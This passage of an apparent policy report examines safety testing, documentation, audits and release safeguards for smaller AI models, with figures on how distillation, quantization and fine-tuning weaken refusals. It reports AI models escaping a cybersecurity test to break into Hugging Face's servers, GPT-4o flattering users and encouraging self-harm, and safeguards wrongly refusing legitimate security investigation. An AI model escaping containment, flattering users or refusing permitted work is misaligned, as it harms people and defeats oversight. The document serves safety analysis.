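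If the provider is uncertain, for example because it lacks information about the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. It can then skip outside evaluation of the risk and some later reporting, but it still has to identify risks and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The rule has three weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The condition on safeguards covers "known" differences, and a developer that never tests its model's refusals may not know of any. A model that qualifies by comparison could presumably become the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up. A small developer that borrows the rule should test refusals and keep comparing new models with the original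 reference.

Achieving a "negligible margin of error" also requires more questions than many benchmarks contain. If two models each answer 100 separate questions and score about 50%, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 4,800 questions per model. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions and the developer compares their answers question by question. CAISI has published statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty and the difficulty of individual questions.

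### Whether safety behaviour survives distillation

A student model can copy its teacher's skills without copying its refusals. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a model distilled from a medical model's harmless answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before distillation. A likely reason is that harmless questions produce few refusals to learn from.

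Distillation can also weaken safety training that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models on harmless instructions. On one test, harmful requests succeeded against the original Gemma model 16% of the time. After distillation, they succeeded 51% of the time if the training text was in the model's usual chat format, and 19% if it was plain text. On another test, however, the success rate against the Llama model rose from 12% to 30% even with plain text.

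The paper attributes the damage mainly to the student's format. But in the two model families where the teacher's and student's formats were varied separately, the largest losses occurred when both used the chat format. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data weakened Gemma's refusals about as much, so further training in general may be the problem.

Developers can deliberately transfer safety behaviour from a teacher model to a student model. In *SafeSteer* (2026), students learned safe behaviour from a teacher altered to refuse nearly everything, without also learning to refuse harmless requests. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a safety gap between teacher and student can remain even after such a transfer, and that larger or more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

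Student models can also acquire unwanted traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from training data unrelated to those traits. A developer therefore can't assume that a student will be harmless because its training text looks harmless. The paper also notes that evaluations of distilled models concentrate on whether the student kept the teacher's skills.

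### Whether it survives compression

The effect of compression depends heavily on the method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine compressed versions, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose main quality score rose by 8 points.

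Milder compression did much less damage. Refusals changed by less than 3 points in versions with five or more bits per parameter and in a different 4-bit format. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise cites research in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Kadadekar used AI judges instead of people, but a second judge confirmed all the dangerous cases.

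Kadadekar also tried a lightweight screen that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline version, and cleared about half of the compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same models, so other developers would have to recalibrate it before using it to decide which versions to test first.

Pruning can weaken refusals too. Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four small models, and the share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The drop may overstate the danger, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with one of 27 set phrases, so garbled text from a damaged model would count as compliance. The pruned models had also lost nearly all their ability in mathematics and using software tools.

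### Comparing Model B with its teacher

Suppose Model B scores below its teacher on every relevant benchmark. The teacher refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and Model B refuses 58. The teacher's owner also filters requests and checks who its customers are, while Model B's developer plans to publish the parameters.

The teacher's owner may have completed a full assessment and sent the report to the AI Office. But if Model B's developer is a different company and can only send requests to the teacher, that developer lacks the insight into the teacher that the Code requires. Access to the parameters would help if the teacher were open-weight, but the developer might still lack other information that a full assessment needs.

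The comparison fails even if the same company owns both models. Model B passes on benchmark scores, but it has weaker safeguards, and publishing its parameters creates new ways to misuse it. In the teacher model's assessment, the risk may have been judged acceptable only because of safeguards that Model B lacks.

The teacher could still be a useful reference if specialists tested it with its safeguards switched off and found that it couldn't do the dangerous task. In that case, a student that scores lower probably can't do it either, though the developer would still need to check that no later training had added the ability.

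Otherwise, the developer has two main options. It can look for an open-weight reference model of similar ability that researchers have tested with its refusals removed, or it can fully assess each dangerous ability that the teacher has. Training Model B to refuse more would help if the developer kept the model on its own servers, but people who download it can remove that training.

A 4-bit copy of Model B that fits on a gaming graphics card needs its own refusal test. The developer should run the test on the exact file it plans to release, since two 4-bit copies made by different methods may behave very differently.

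### How light testing goes wrong

The most common danger is weak elicitation. The Code requires evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, for example by improving prompts, adding tools, fine-tuning the model or giving it more time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that rule with the practices that eight leading developers report. These practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts at each question in weapons-related tests.

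A quick test with one attempt per task can miss capabilities that show up over repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a user who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

Good refusal training can also make a capable model look incapable, because a model gets no marks for a test question it declines to answer. The ability becomes visible again when someone removes that training or damages it by compressing the model. Developers should count refusals separately from wrong answers and, if possible, run capability tests on a version without refusal training.

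Another mistake is to test the model alone when customers will use a product with tools. Suppose the medical note-taker can send prescriptions to a pharmacy. Its score on a medical exam doesn't show whether it will send a prescription for the wrong patient or follow an instruction hidden in an email. The developer has to test the finished product with the permissions it will have in use.

General guidance on automated testing doesn't fill this gap. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, agents that use tools, or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to other guides for agent testing. A developer that followed only this document could run benchmarks well and still miss its product's main risks.

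Developers may also mistake a good score for proof of safety. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 6%. Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

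Simple tests can also raise false alarms. NIST points out that a model may seem dangerous on a simple benchmark but fail under realistic conditions, because causing harm usually takes a chain of steps and the model may help with only some of them. False alarms and missed dangers are both easier to spot if the developer records the model version, tools and number of attempts along with the score. Model A's developer can report that the model scored about the same as a well-studied one on 400 biology questions, but can't conclude from this that Model A is safe.

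## Documentation and independent review

When a developer tests its own model, outsiders have to trust its account of the results. Documentation gives independent reviewers something to check. EU law already requires documentation for models far below the frontier. But neither the EU's rules for ordinary general-purpose models nor the frontier laws of the three US states require outside review of such models.

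### What EU law requires of every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The provider must:

- write technical documentation and keep it up to date
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

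A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The technical documentation covers the model's design, training, data, computing, energy use and test results. The provider doesn't have to publish it, but must give it to the AI Office on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small, low-risk model can write less.

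Companies that build on the model receive a separate document, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists its minimum contents. The medical company that fine-tunes Model A could use it to learn how long a consultation the model can process at once and where the training data came from. If Model A's developer refused to provide the document, the medical company could complain to the AI Office. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complaints are treated confidentially but can't be anonymous.

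The copyright policy deals mainly with opt-outs. EU law lets copyright holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the provider must find and respect these opt-outs.

Providers must use an official template for the public summary. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the template covers the types and amounts of data, the sources, any synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The Commission wants a narrative description without technical detail, to protect trade secrets. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to publish a summary. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these providers may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why.

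The EU has the clearest existing case of a lower tier with its own duties. It gives all providers a short list of duties and adds safety duties for systemic-risk models, whereas the US state laws impose no duties on a developer whose models are all below the compute threshold. The Code of Practice follows the same plan as the EU rules. Its Transparency chapter covers the documents that all providers need and includes a ready-made form for the first two. The European Commission (2025) put the extra documentation for systemic-risk models in the Safety and Security chapter.

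Model A's developer would have to produce the following:

| Item | Main contents for Model A | Still required under a free and open-source licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, 8 billion parameters, training and testing methods, data, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, energy use, test results | No |
| Information for companies that build on it | Suitable and forbidden uses, licence, input and output formats, software needed, type and origin of the data | No |
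| Copyright policy | How the developer finds and respects opt-outs when collecting text | Yes |
| Public training summary | Sources and approximate size of the 15 trillion tokens, synthetic data, removal of illegal content | Yes |
| EU representative | A named representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No |

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, the developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The Commission reasons that open models already provide transparency. Developers must still provide the training summary, presumably because a model's parameters don't show what it was trained on.

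Systemic-risk models don't get these exemptions, so if Model B counts as one, its developer needs the full documentation even if it gives the model away. Whether or not Model B is a systemic-risk model, its public summary has to describe the text the teacher generated.

The main weakness of this tier is that its duties concern information rather than safety. Article 53 requires the provider to document its testing but doesn't prescribe specific tests. The public sees only the training summary, so a journalist could learn roughly where Model A's training text came from, but not how often the model gave dangerous medical advice.

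### How much smaller developers disclose

Many providers, including the largest, were slow to publish even the training summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models four months after the duty to publish them took effect.

On August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published its first count of public summaries of training content in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab graded the summaries on transparency and usefulness using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None named the specific websites the provider had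 crawled, although the template calls for this. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

According to Mondaq, the companies that later received the AI Office's formal requests for summaries had also stayed out of informal talks with it. The requests probably date from August 24, as *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) states. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on August 26. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

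The AI Accountability Lab now counts 80 summaries on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, so enforcement may have helped. Small models can also be well documented. The lab found that some providers publish good summaries and described its discussions with Hugging Face about the SmolLM models as constructive.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on disclosure beyond training data. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its training compute, data sources and test methods. The average score was about 40.

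A company's size and closeness to the frontier did not predict its score well. The top three were IBM, which scored 95, and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. The three averaged 78. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including OpenAI and Google, all scored in the middle, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

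Scores also depended partly on whether a company made the effort to report its practices. Wan and colleagues asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't provide one. The three lowest scorers were all among those six. A small developer that reports its practices can therefore be more transparent than a frontier company.

Disclosure can also get worse. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its main model, slightly less than for Model A, but in 2025 it did not disclose its training compute. The average score for all companies fell from 58 to 40 over the same period, although Wan and colleagues also changed many of the indicators and added companies. The index does not cover the many developers smaller than AI21 Labs.

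### Published results, researcher access and red-teaming

The cheapest way to invite outside review is to publish test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. These details include the exact model version, the questions or their source, the number of attempts, and how the developer counted refusals. Anyone who can use the model and run a standard benchmark can then repeat the tests. The automated test of 2,000 questions described earlier would cost Model A's developer about $3 in computing, plus some staff time to write up the results.

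Companies often leave out the details that make such results useful. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether Model A solved 15 cybersecurity tasks through skill or by repeating memorised answers.

The next step is to give independent researchers free access. If 100 researchers each generate 10 million tokens with Model A, the computing costs about $1,350 on the same assumptions as the $3 test. The developer also needs someone to answer questions, and should promise not to ban or sue people who try to break the safeguards in good faith. The researchers bring their own expertise, but they choose what to study and may ignore an obscure model. Researchers already have more access to an open-weight model than most companies would give them.

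A developer that wants answers to particular questions can hire red-teamers with skills suited to the hazard. Testing the medical note-taker requires clinicians and someone who knows how to hide instructions in a document, while testing Model B may require specialists in biology or cyberattacks. At the $1,000 per person per day assumed earlier, two people working for ten days cost $20,000, less than 2% of the cost of training Model A.

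Red-teamers should get the version the developer plans to release, and preferably also one without filters or refusal training. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies offered their outside testers. OpenAI provided both kinds of access for GPT-5, and the longest continuous testing period before release was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind allowed three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters off. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

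The contract also affects how much outsiders can trust the findings. OpenAI, for example, has the final say on which of its testers' findings appear in its published report on a model. A small developer could add credibility at no cost by letting its red-teamers publish whatever they find, after a short delay to fix any flaws.

### Full audits

An auditor examines the company as well as the model, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify frontier developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

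Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions with filters on or off, company documents, a few key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
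| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

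The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Even AAL-1 is out of proportion for Model A, since it would add 25% to 50% to the $1.2 million training cost. It also provides limited assurance, because the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements and can miss concealment or abilities that only skilled testers can draw out.

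The proposal deliberately leaves out most non-frontier systems. It has a one-year cutoff and deals mainly with models whose parameters are not public. Model B might be within a year of the frontier, but only part of the proposal would apply to it because its developer plans to publish its parameters. Companies that only build products on other companies' models are also outside the scope. Brundage and colleagues say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The medical company therefore can't get complete assurance from an audit of its own work alone.

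In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that auditors could cover these systems with separate thresholds for particular "risk verticals". For example, a DNA model like Evo 2 could qualify for a biology audit, and a small model trained on hacking tools for a cybersecurity audit. This approach is promising for non-frontier systems because the developer would pay only for specialists in the relevant risk. But they make the suggestion in a single sentence, and don't say where the thresholds should be or what such an audit would cost.

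### When outside review is compulsory

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers. They must have one every year from January 1, 2028, according to Mondaq. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general on request. The law would not require an audit for Model A or Model B, because both are below its compute threshold.

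Besides the "similarly safe or safer" rule, the EU's Code of Practice exempts providers from outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This avoids blocking a release because of a shortage that the provider didn't cause, but it gives providers little reason to search hard. Illinois instead gave the market until 2028 to train more auditors.

Small developers would probably need such an exemption more often. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators currently choose work partly by how risky a system is and how much they can learn from it. Model A would rank below almost any new frontier model on both criteria.

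In the expert survey mentioned earlier, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), 94% of those who responded to the statement agreed that laboratories should increase outside scrutiny in proportion to their models' capabilities. Of the 92 people invited to take the survey, 51 replied. The result implies less scrutiny for weaker models, though not necessarily none.

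The questions covered only leading laboratories, and about half of the respondents worked at one. Schuett and colleagues think the findings might be relevant to other AI companies because most of the practices aren't specific to those laboratories. But they suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement, and say it is unclear what proportionate scrutiny would involve in practice. It could mean larger red teams, more methods or more time. The result supports the principle but doesn't show how much review a model like Model A should get.

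### Whether light reviews are worth having

One objection to extending outside review is that there are too few people to do it well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If four people spent three months auditing each of the 201 models that Epoch AI had identified above the EU's lower threshold, the audits would take about 200 person-years. That could occupy most of these specialists for a year and leave few to examine the most dangerous models.

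A sudden legal requirement for audits could also lower their quality. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might rush out poor reports to meet demand, and that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a favourable report. Customers may then trust an "audited" product more than the evidence justifies, which is worse than having no audit. Start-ups that can't afford even a basic audit might not release their products.

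Sharing tests would let the available experts cover more systems. Much of the cost of a specialist test comes from writing and checking the questions. If a set of biology questions costs $100,000 to prepare and 20 developers split the cost equally, each pays $5,000. A public institute could keep some of the questions secret and run them itself, so developers can't train their models on the answers. Reviewers can also examine a popular base model once for all the products built on it, although each product still needs its own tests because fine-tuning and compression can weaken safeguards.

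Regulators can also check a random sample of published results. Suppose 200 small developers publish their results in the same format and a regulator reruns the tests of 20 each year. If a rerun always exposes false results, the regulator has a 10% chance of catching any one dishonest developer in a year and a 27% chance over three years. That could be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large. The sample provides much weaker evidence about the whole group. Even if all 20 reruns confirm the published results, about 26 of the 200 developers could still have misreported theirs.

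These methods work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model refuses certain requests. They are less useful for finding new dangers or judging whether a company's managers take safety seriously. Light reviews are therefore worth having if reviewers state exactly what they examined. For example, a red-teamer could report that in ten days of testing one named version of the note-taker, they found no way to make it send a prescription to the wrong patient. The customer can then see that the finding doesn't cover other risks and may no longer hold after the next update.

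## Release decisions, safeguards and security

Once a developer has its test results, and perhaps an outsider's report on them, it has to decide who gets the model and with what protections. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a four-level scheme that bases this decision on the assessed risk.

### The four levels of risk

| Assessed risk to public safety | Release rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions from frontier regulation | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones |
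| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the parameters from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Release only with state-of-the-art safeguards, after checking that they work | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could, without safeguards, help someone make pathogens that evade them |
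| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably reduce | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture unaided |

The levels cover only severe risks to public safety. A medical note-taker that often writes down the wrong dose could be at the lowest level and still be unfit for sale.

The lowest level is harder to reach than the example suggests, because the model must be extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk even after substantial later improvements, such as fine-tuning or new software built around it. A transcription tool easily meets this requirement, but a general chat model that its developer has tested only lightly will more often belong in the second level.

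Most non-frontier systems fall into one of these two levels. Anderljung and colleagues judged that even the best general models of 2023 belonged there, and many of the small models and products in use today are no more capable than those models. The most likely exceptions are specialist biology models and general models only a few months behind the frontier.

For biology, a threshold that large AI companies already use can mark where a model leaves the second level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that six member companies set nearly the same threshold. A model reaches it when people with little scientific training are significantly more able to obtain, make or use a biological weapon with the model than with their other resources alone.

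The companies compare their models with different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, and Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the assessment. A new model that only matches free models people can already download adds nothing by Amazon's measure but could still cross OpenAI's threshold. The same model could therefore be in the first level or the third, so a developer should state its baseline along with the level.

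### What the second level requires

Anderljung and colleagues don't define "high-risk parties", but a small developer could reasonably include people under sanctions, anonymous customers and anyone who won't say why they want the parameters. It could give the parameters only to named customers whose contracts forbid sharing the files. This would not be a problem for the medical company that fine-tunes Model A, because it is an identifiable business with an obvious purpose.

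Publishing a model's parameters gives them to everyone, including high-risk parties. A developer that follows the rule therefore has to run a second-level model on its own servers during the monitoring period, and can publish the parameters only afterwards, if nothing alarming has happened.

The twelve-month wait is only an example, and evidence from similar models can justify a shorter one. Twelve months is a long time when the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. If people have used free models like Model A for a year without signs of severe harm, Model A's developer already knows much of what its own monitoring would show. Model B's developer has a weaker case for a shorter wait, because a model distilled from a frontier teacher may have abilities that other models of its size lack.

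*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes several stages between closed and open release. A developer can begin with a small group of testers, or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer may not want to restrict that fine-tuning much, because it is trying to learn what people would do with an open version.

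More technical forms of partial release are not ready for most small developers. In one, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. In another, the developer encrypts the parameters so that the model works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Model A has 8 billion.

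### Refusal training

The cheapest safeguard is to train the model to decline harmful requests. If Model A's developer uses 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, training takes about eight minutes on one H100 chip and costs less than a dollar. Preparing the examples costs more, since checking them at one minute each takes a person about 170 hours.

A model trained this way may also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A nurse might ask what dose of a drug is lethal in order to avoid giving it. For the medical note-taker, such refusals could be a bigger problem than misuse.

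A downloaded model keeps its refusal training in its parameters, but that training is easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked such defences, including those designed to resist tampering, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training. People have published thousands of text models modified to remove their safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the medical company should test them again after training the model on its own data.

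### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's answers. It usually adds proportionally more computing when the model is small. A filter with 1 billion parameters that processes every token adds about 12.5% to the computing needed to run Model A, but 0.1% for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. A small developer could use a smaller filter or check only suspicious requests, but would probably miss more.

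False alarms are a problem because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it could catch.

Some of those harmless requests may be important. In the Hugging Face breach mentioned earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the company's servers. Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate, but their safeguards wrongly classified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that other security researchers have complained about overly strict safeguards.

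*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that anyone who runs an open model can trivially switch off its filters. Casper and colleagues still consider it valuable to publish a filter alongside the model. The medical company, for example, has good reason to leave it on.

### Customer checks and limits on fine-tuning

A developer that checks who its customers are can refuse access to people it has reason to distrust and ban those who misuse the model. The cost of these checks depends more on the number of customers than on the size of the model. A company that sells to 50 clinics already knows its customers. The developer of a free chatbot with a million users would have to pay for a million checks, and would lose users who lack suitable documents or want to stay anonymous.

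Checks on users can also make other safeguards less restrictive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database. The company could then give the model access to the database when it is helping a trusted vaccine researcher, but not when it is helping an unknown user. This works only while the company controls access to both the model and the database.

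Anderljung and colleagues include limits on fine-tuning among the safeguards for the third level, to stop customers from strengthening a dangerous ability. A developer can screen the data customers upload, or not offer fine-tuning at all. Screening takes staff time and can miss disguised material. Model A's developer would lose some of its best customers, including the medical company, if it didn't offer fine-tuning.

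Neither safeguard remains effective after a model is openly released. A licence can forbid certain changes, but the developer can't see most of what people do with their copies. Researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's parameters which earlier model it came from. These methods could help a developer enforce its licence against a company that sells a modified copy, but not against someone who uses one in private.

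The third level's main safeguards therefore all depend on the developer running the model, so an open-weight model that needs them can't comply with the scheme.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

If a model never learns a dangerous subject, nobody can bring out the knowledge just by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of Model A, with and without text on potentially dangerous biology. A quick keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents and flagged the rest. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the milder version, they used a small AI classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove for the last part of training.

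The filtered models did much worse on questions about a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards applied after training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so a company that adapts a filtered model to an unrelated task is unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident.

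The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. With the same computation per token, filtering Model A's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $9,000. But the whole filtering run took 80 H100 chips about a day and a half, far longer than the classifier's computation would take at training speed. If Model A's developer filtered as inefficiently, it would cost about $240,000, a fifth of the training budget. The real cost should be well below that, since the keyword search doesn't need expensive AI chips.

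The stricter filter discarded 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless, so a filtered model might be less helpful to a virologist. Filtering may also work poorly for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. They also cite research in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

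A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous subjects, helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. The added risk may be small if the information is easy to find, because the person could read it without the model.

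Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs specific facts to help with a scientific task but not to be abusive.

The protection is also less durable in absolute terms than "ten times better" suggests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse it in O'Brien and colleagues' model for less than $100 in computing. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. The harmless research material O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should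 be harder to assemble.

That obstacle is much smaller for some biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the data. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better, but the filtered models gained only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost about $80 and used less than half a percent of the compute used for its original training. Viral sequences are available in public databases, so nobody has to create the missing data.

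*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that some of the predictive ability that data filtering was meant to keep out of the DNA model Evo 2 could be drawn out without retraining it. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard for an open biology model if the missing data are public, though it is still worth doing for an open language model.

### Why open release is the hardest choice

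In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading their own copies of that model, more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

A developer planning an open release should judge the model by what other people could modify it to do. Few developers do this. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful and testing how dangerous it became before release.

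Open release also has large benefits. The British bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Open weights also let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. For example, the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

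Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, defends open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories and quotes its argument that closed models aren't inherently safe, since they can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That argument is a good reason to test closed models too, but it doesn't solve the problem of recalling an open one.

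Anthropic did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open models. He disagrees with the letter's claim that open release makes safeguards easier to develop. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus long before others could organise a defence. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but this commercial interest doesn't make his argument about viruses less valid.

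### Minimal duties for smaller open models

Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for open releases that would begin at a tenth or a hundredth of the frontier threshold. If that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the requirements would begin at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. Model A, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall just below the lower cutoff. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be covered only if the lower cutoff were used. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the lower cutoff would be 10^23 FLOP and would cover both Model A and Model B.

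The possibility that someone could train an open model past the threshold is a weak reason to cover models as small as Model A, whose training used only 0.7% of 10^26 FLOP. Starting with Model A would save a developer only $1.2 million, leaving about $168 million of training to pay for at the chip prices used earlier. Even starting with a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would save only 10%. The laws of California and New York might already cover the company that did the extra training.

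A better reason for minimal duties is that a small amount of further training, far below any threshold, can restore or add a dangerous ability, and the original developer can't take the model back.

Anderljung and colleagues don't say what the duties should be. A light version might require a developer to test a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, assign the model to one of the four levels, and publish the results and reasons before releasing the parameters. Where automated tests are enough, this would cost a few dollars in computing and take several days of staff time.

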